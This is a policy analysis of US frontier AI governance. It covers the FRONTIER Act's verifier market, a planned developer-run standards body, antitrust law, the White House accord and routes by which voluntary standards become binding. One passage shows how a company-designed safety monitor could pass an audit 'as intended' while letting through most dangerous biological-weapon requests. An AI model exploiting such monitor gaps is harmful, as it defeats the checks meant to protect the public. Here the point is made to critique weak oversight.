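Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, replies that AI changes too fast for Congress to write perfect rules and leave them unchanged. It praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard and letting licensed verifiers compete to improve their methods. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* traces the idea to "regulatory markets", a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark in which government would set the objectives and license private organizations to achieve them.

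Hadfield adds in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that a market for IVOs would draw investment and talent into the science of measuring AI, which gets a tiny fraction of the money spent on building it. The Foundation for American Innovation expects the founders of IVOs to include former engineers from AI companies. Commerce would have to decide how recently these founders could have worked for a developer, because the bill requires IVOs to be independent of the industry.

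The reply is convincing about test methods. A law that fixed the number of attempts or the token allowance in 2026 would probably be too lenient by 2028, given how much those settings have changed scores. The reply is much less convincing about how much risk the public should accept. Congress could forbid the release of a model that lets an untrained person make a known biological weapon, and leave assessors to work out how to test for it. The FRONTIER Act's standard is public, but so general that two honest assessors could apply it to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

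Commerce could find out how often that happens by having several IVOs assess the same model separately, much as medical laboratories check their accuracy by testing identical samples and comparing the results. The bill already lets Commerce order extra assessments to reproduce or validate a finding. If the IVOs agreed, the general standard might be enough. If one estimated the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent and another at 3 percent, Commerce would have evidence for a more specific rule, which it could include in the minimum requirements it must write for assessments under the bill.

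## The developers' own standards body and the White House accord

While the FRONTIER Act was in committee, three of the companies it would regulate were planning to write standards without a law. OpenAI said on September 15, 2026, that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's July proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other known details of the plan come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site.

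### What the three companies plan

The companies were discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei published his September 12 essay asking developers to slow down and coordinate, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. By September 24 they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The companies had wanted a federal supervisor, but the administration's own plan stalled, and the White House told them to reach consensus within the industry first.

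Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that SAFA would write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, set qualifications for auditors and support outside organizations that test models before release. SAFA would also define how developers' voluntary safety promises should work in practice. Most of this is technical standard-setting, but the last task could include setting thresholds. If a developer has promised not to release a model with "dangerous" biological capabilities, whoever defines "dangerous" decides which models the developer may release under that promise.

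According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, SAFA would also write the criteria for which models need assessment. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round, but SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The same account describes worries that rivals, especially open-source developers, would struggle to help write the standards. The founders would therefore control which models need assessment, a decision Thomas wants to leave to a government supervisor.

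The working group has reportedly considered Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, a former adviser to Biden, for chief executive. Paul Christiano is a possible scientific adviser. He already advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, so he would have ties both to a member company and to the government unit best placed to check SAFA's work. Some members of the group want SAFA to run tests itself because they think CAISI has too few resources. That would solve a real problem, but the companies being tested would also be funding the tests.

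It is still unclear who could join SAFA and whether independent directors would hold a majority. Stan reported in late September that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. SAFA does not seem to have launched by early December.

### What SAFA could enforce

SAFA could publish standards as soon as it opened, and its members could agree by contract to follow them. A member that broke the contract might owe SAFA money or lose its vote. But American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed payment far larger than the likely loss from a breach, and SAFA would lose little if a member released an untested model. SAFA could not subpoena a company's records, fine an outsider or order anyone to withdraw a model.

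Suppose skipping a test would let a developer release a model 30 days early and earn an extra $40 million a day, and its contract with SAFA required it to pay $50 million for skipping the test. The developer would take in $1.2 billion and pay $50 million, apart from any damage to its reputation. It might also be able to resign from SAFA before the release. Contracts would work better for cheap duties, such as reporting incidents in a common format, than for long delays. The nuclear industry's private institute partly avoided this weakness because a utility that left could lose insurance it was legally required to have.

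SAFA's members might be able to pressure outsiders. Google rents computing power to other developers, for example, and could agree with the other members not to host any model that had failed SAFA's tests. This would give SAFA much more influence but would also create a serious antitrust problem.

### Antitrust limits

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most technical standards under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

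Refusing to deal with companies that lack a private body's approval is legally risky. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer claimed that a gas industry association had denied its burner a seal of approval after unfair tests, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead. If SAFA rejected a developer's model and members' cloud services then turned the developer away, the developer could bring a similar claim.

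Manipulating the vote on a standard can also break the law. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model electrical code. They won by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies later argued that the immunity for lobbying covered them, since many states and cities adopted the code as law. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), largely because people with a financial interest in the result had made the decision. SAFA would be vulnerable in the same way if three developers could outvote everyone else on a test that their competitors were likely to fail.

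An agreement among developers to slow down would be harder to defend under antitrust law than an agreement on shared tests. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had stopped its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept the harm of competition itself as a defense. Developers who agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. If they agreed only on how to test models, they could still compete to pass the tests first.

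Four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in California on September 18 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They claim that the companies made an illegal pact when Sam Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that slower progress will make subscriptions less valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* adds that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to a July statement about competitive pressure against slowing down alone. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to the companies asking government for regulation.

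The public endorsements look like weak evidence, because supporting an idea is different from agreeing to delay a particular model. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if SAFA adopted a schedule of delays or a shared limit on training.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies don't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. Companies could probably publish a test method without one, but a joint slowdown would need legal protection.

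The White House encouraged the companies to reach a consensus, but the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said he is deeply suspicious of AI companies that seek exemptions. Informal encouragement would not protect the companies in court. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity even if officials had known of their price-fixing scheme and tacitly approved it.

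Some existing laws offer limited antitrust protection. If a standards organization notifies the government of its work, a 2004 statute subjects it to the rule of reason and limits its liability to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The statute doesn't protect the participating companies, however, and the organization must have open procedures, a balance of interests and an appeals process. A body run by three developers might not qualify. The Defense Production Act also lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants an antitrust defense. The government used such agreements for medical supplies during COVID-19, but using them for an AI slowdown would be new.

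### The accord and its deadlines

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a short document usually called the White House accord. That day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

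The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord's text. Each company promises internal controls on dangers such as hacking and biological threats, and an internal team to make sure the controls work. An independent auditor or evaluator will assess them, and an independent committee of the company's board will oversee the arrangement. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices.

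The auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides how they are intended to operate. For example, a company might design a monitor to flag a request only when it estimates at least a 95 percent chance that the user wants to make a biological weapon. An auditor could confirm that the monitor was operating as intended even if it put most dangerous requests at 80 percent and let them through. The accord does not specify a maximum risk or the qualifications an auditor needs. SAFA's planned standards for auditors could fill part of that gap.

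On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on dates. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard published Reuters' summary of the White House statement.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce how the company will introduce technical controls on its models |
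| January 31, 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

This list gives no deadline for the technical controls themselves. In a longer quotation in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the White House describes the December announcement as a "roadmap and timeline" for introducing these controls.

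The phrase "minimum internal standards" most naturally means that each company writes its own. The signatories could agree on a common minimum at their regular meetings, but the quoted statement does not require one or give an agency the power to reject a company's standards. The signatories have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor could then point out weaknesses in a draft, but one that helped write the standards would later be checking its own work.

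A company that breaks the accord faces no specific penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* says the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The administration could still punish a company by other means, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic's models in June, but a company could not predict such a punishment from the accord. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* generally welcomes the accord but criticizes it for leaving unclear when and how the government may intervene.

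The promise to meet regularly adds to the antitrust risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring raised this concern in October in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The president's signature does not remove the risk, because he cannot exempt companies from the Sherman Act by signing a pledge with them.

### How a voluntary standard can become binding

The FTC may already be able to enforce some of these promises. It can act against companies that deceive their customers, and the Cato Institute article suggests that it could use this power against a developer that broke a public commitment. The FTC would have to show that the developer had misled customers about something that mattered to them. That would be difficult to show for a promise of "robust" controls, but easier for a promise to run a named test before every release. SAFA could make the promises easier to enforce by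 making them more precise, but the risk of enforcement also gives developers a reason to keep them vague. The FTC usually obtains an order after a first deception, and can seek fines if the company violates it.

Government contracts could have a faster effect. A federal agency could refuse to buy a model unless its developer certified that it had passed SAFA's test. A developer that knowingly lied to get the contract could owe triple the government's losses under the False Claims Act. Federal policy already encourages agencies to use private consensus standards where practical, although SAFA would need fairly open procedures to count as a consensus body. The requirement would apply only to companies that want to sell to the government. An agency can usually add a term to a single contract without public comment, so a private standard could gain considerable force with little public debate.

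An insurer could likewise refuse to cover a developer that did not follow SAFA's standards. Insurers have their own money at stake, so their approval would be some evidence that a standard reduces risk. But a wealthy developer could go without insurance.

Courts can also consider a voluntary standard when judging whether a company took reasonable care. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer that skipped a test most of its competitors ran would have trouble defending itself. One that ran the test would have evidence of reasonable care, but a jury could still decide that the test was too weak. According to the Cato Institute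 article, audits will help courts tell negligence from an accident. A court would usually consider the standard only after someone had suffered harm.

An agency or legislature can adopt a private standard as law. A federal agency that refers to a private standard in a regulation normally adopts one edition, so a later edition becomes binding only if the agency decides to adopt it. Requiring a new decision each time gives the public a chance to object and avoids the constitutional problem of letting a private body change the law whenever it revises a test. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, SAFA's standards might be the most complete draft available when Commerce began writing its minimum requirements.

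### A useful start or a head start for the industry

Supporters can argue that SAFA and the accord would put basic safeguards in place while Congress debates, and give lawmakers something tested to build on. The voluntary commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 partly support this argument. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites an MIT Technology Review investigation that found progress on testing and security a year later, but less on public reports about what systems could do. It was also unclear whether the commitments had caused the progress. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories in late 2024 whether they would keep their commitments under Trump, only some explicitly said yes.

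Critics think the companies will decide what goes into later laws before the public has a say. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and said the real dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. He has a commercial interest in that dispute, but he does not seem to oppose voluntary standards themselves. In November, Cohere joined OpenAI, Anthropic and six governments in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits signatories to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the pledge.

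The critics' concern is realistic because a standard becomes more expensive to replace once companies have built software around it, trained auditors to use it and written it into contracts. CSIS found that state legislatures have also been more willing to pass modest AI bills that mirror industry practice. The federal timetable adds to the companies' advantage. Trump announced his "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4 and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around February 1, 2027, a day after the companies' minimum standards. The task force must also consult consumers and public interest groups, but they will not have comparable working standards to offer.

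For test methods, the benefits of an early start probably outweigh this danger, because researchers can try a published test, find its faults and propose a better one. The danger is greater if SAFA also decides which companies its standards cover or how much risk is acceptable, because a later government would have to take an advantage away from the companies that made those choices. SAFA could leave both questions open and publish its drafts, votes and any objections from outsiders.

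A government can also demand improvements when it adopts an industry's standards, as FERC did with standards for the power grid. An AI agency could do the same with AI standards if it had enough technical staff to find their weaknesses.
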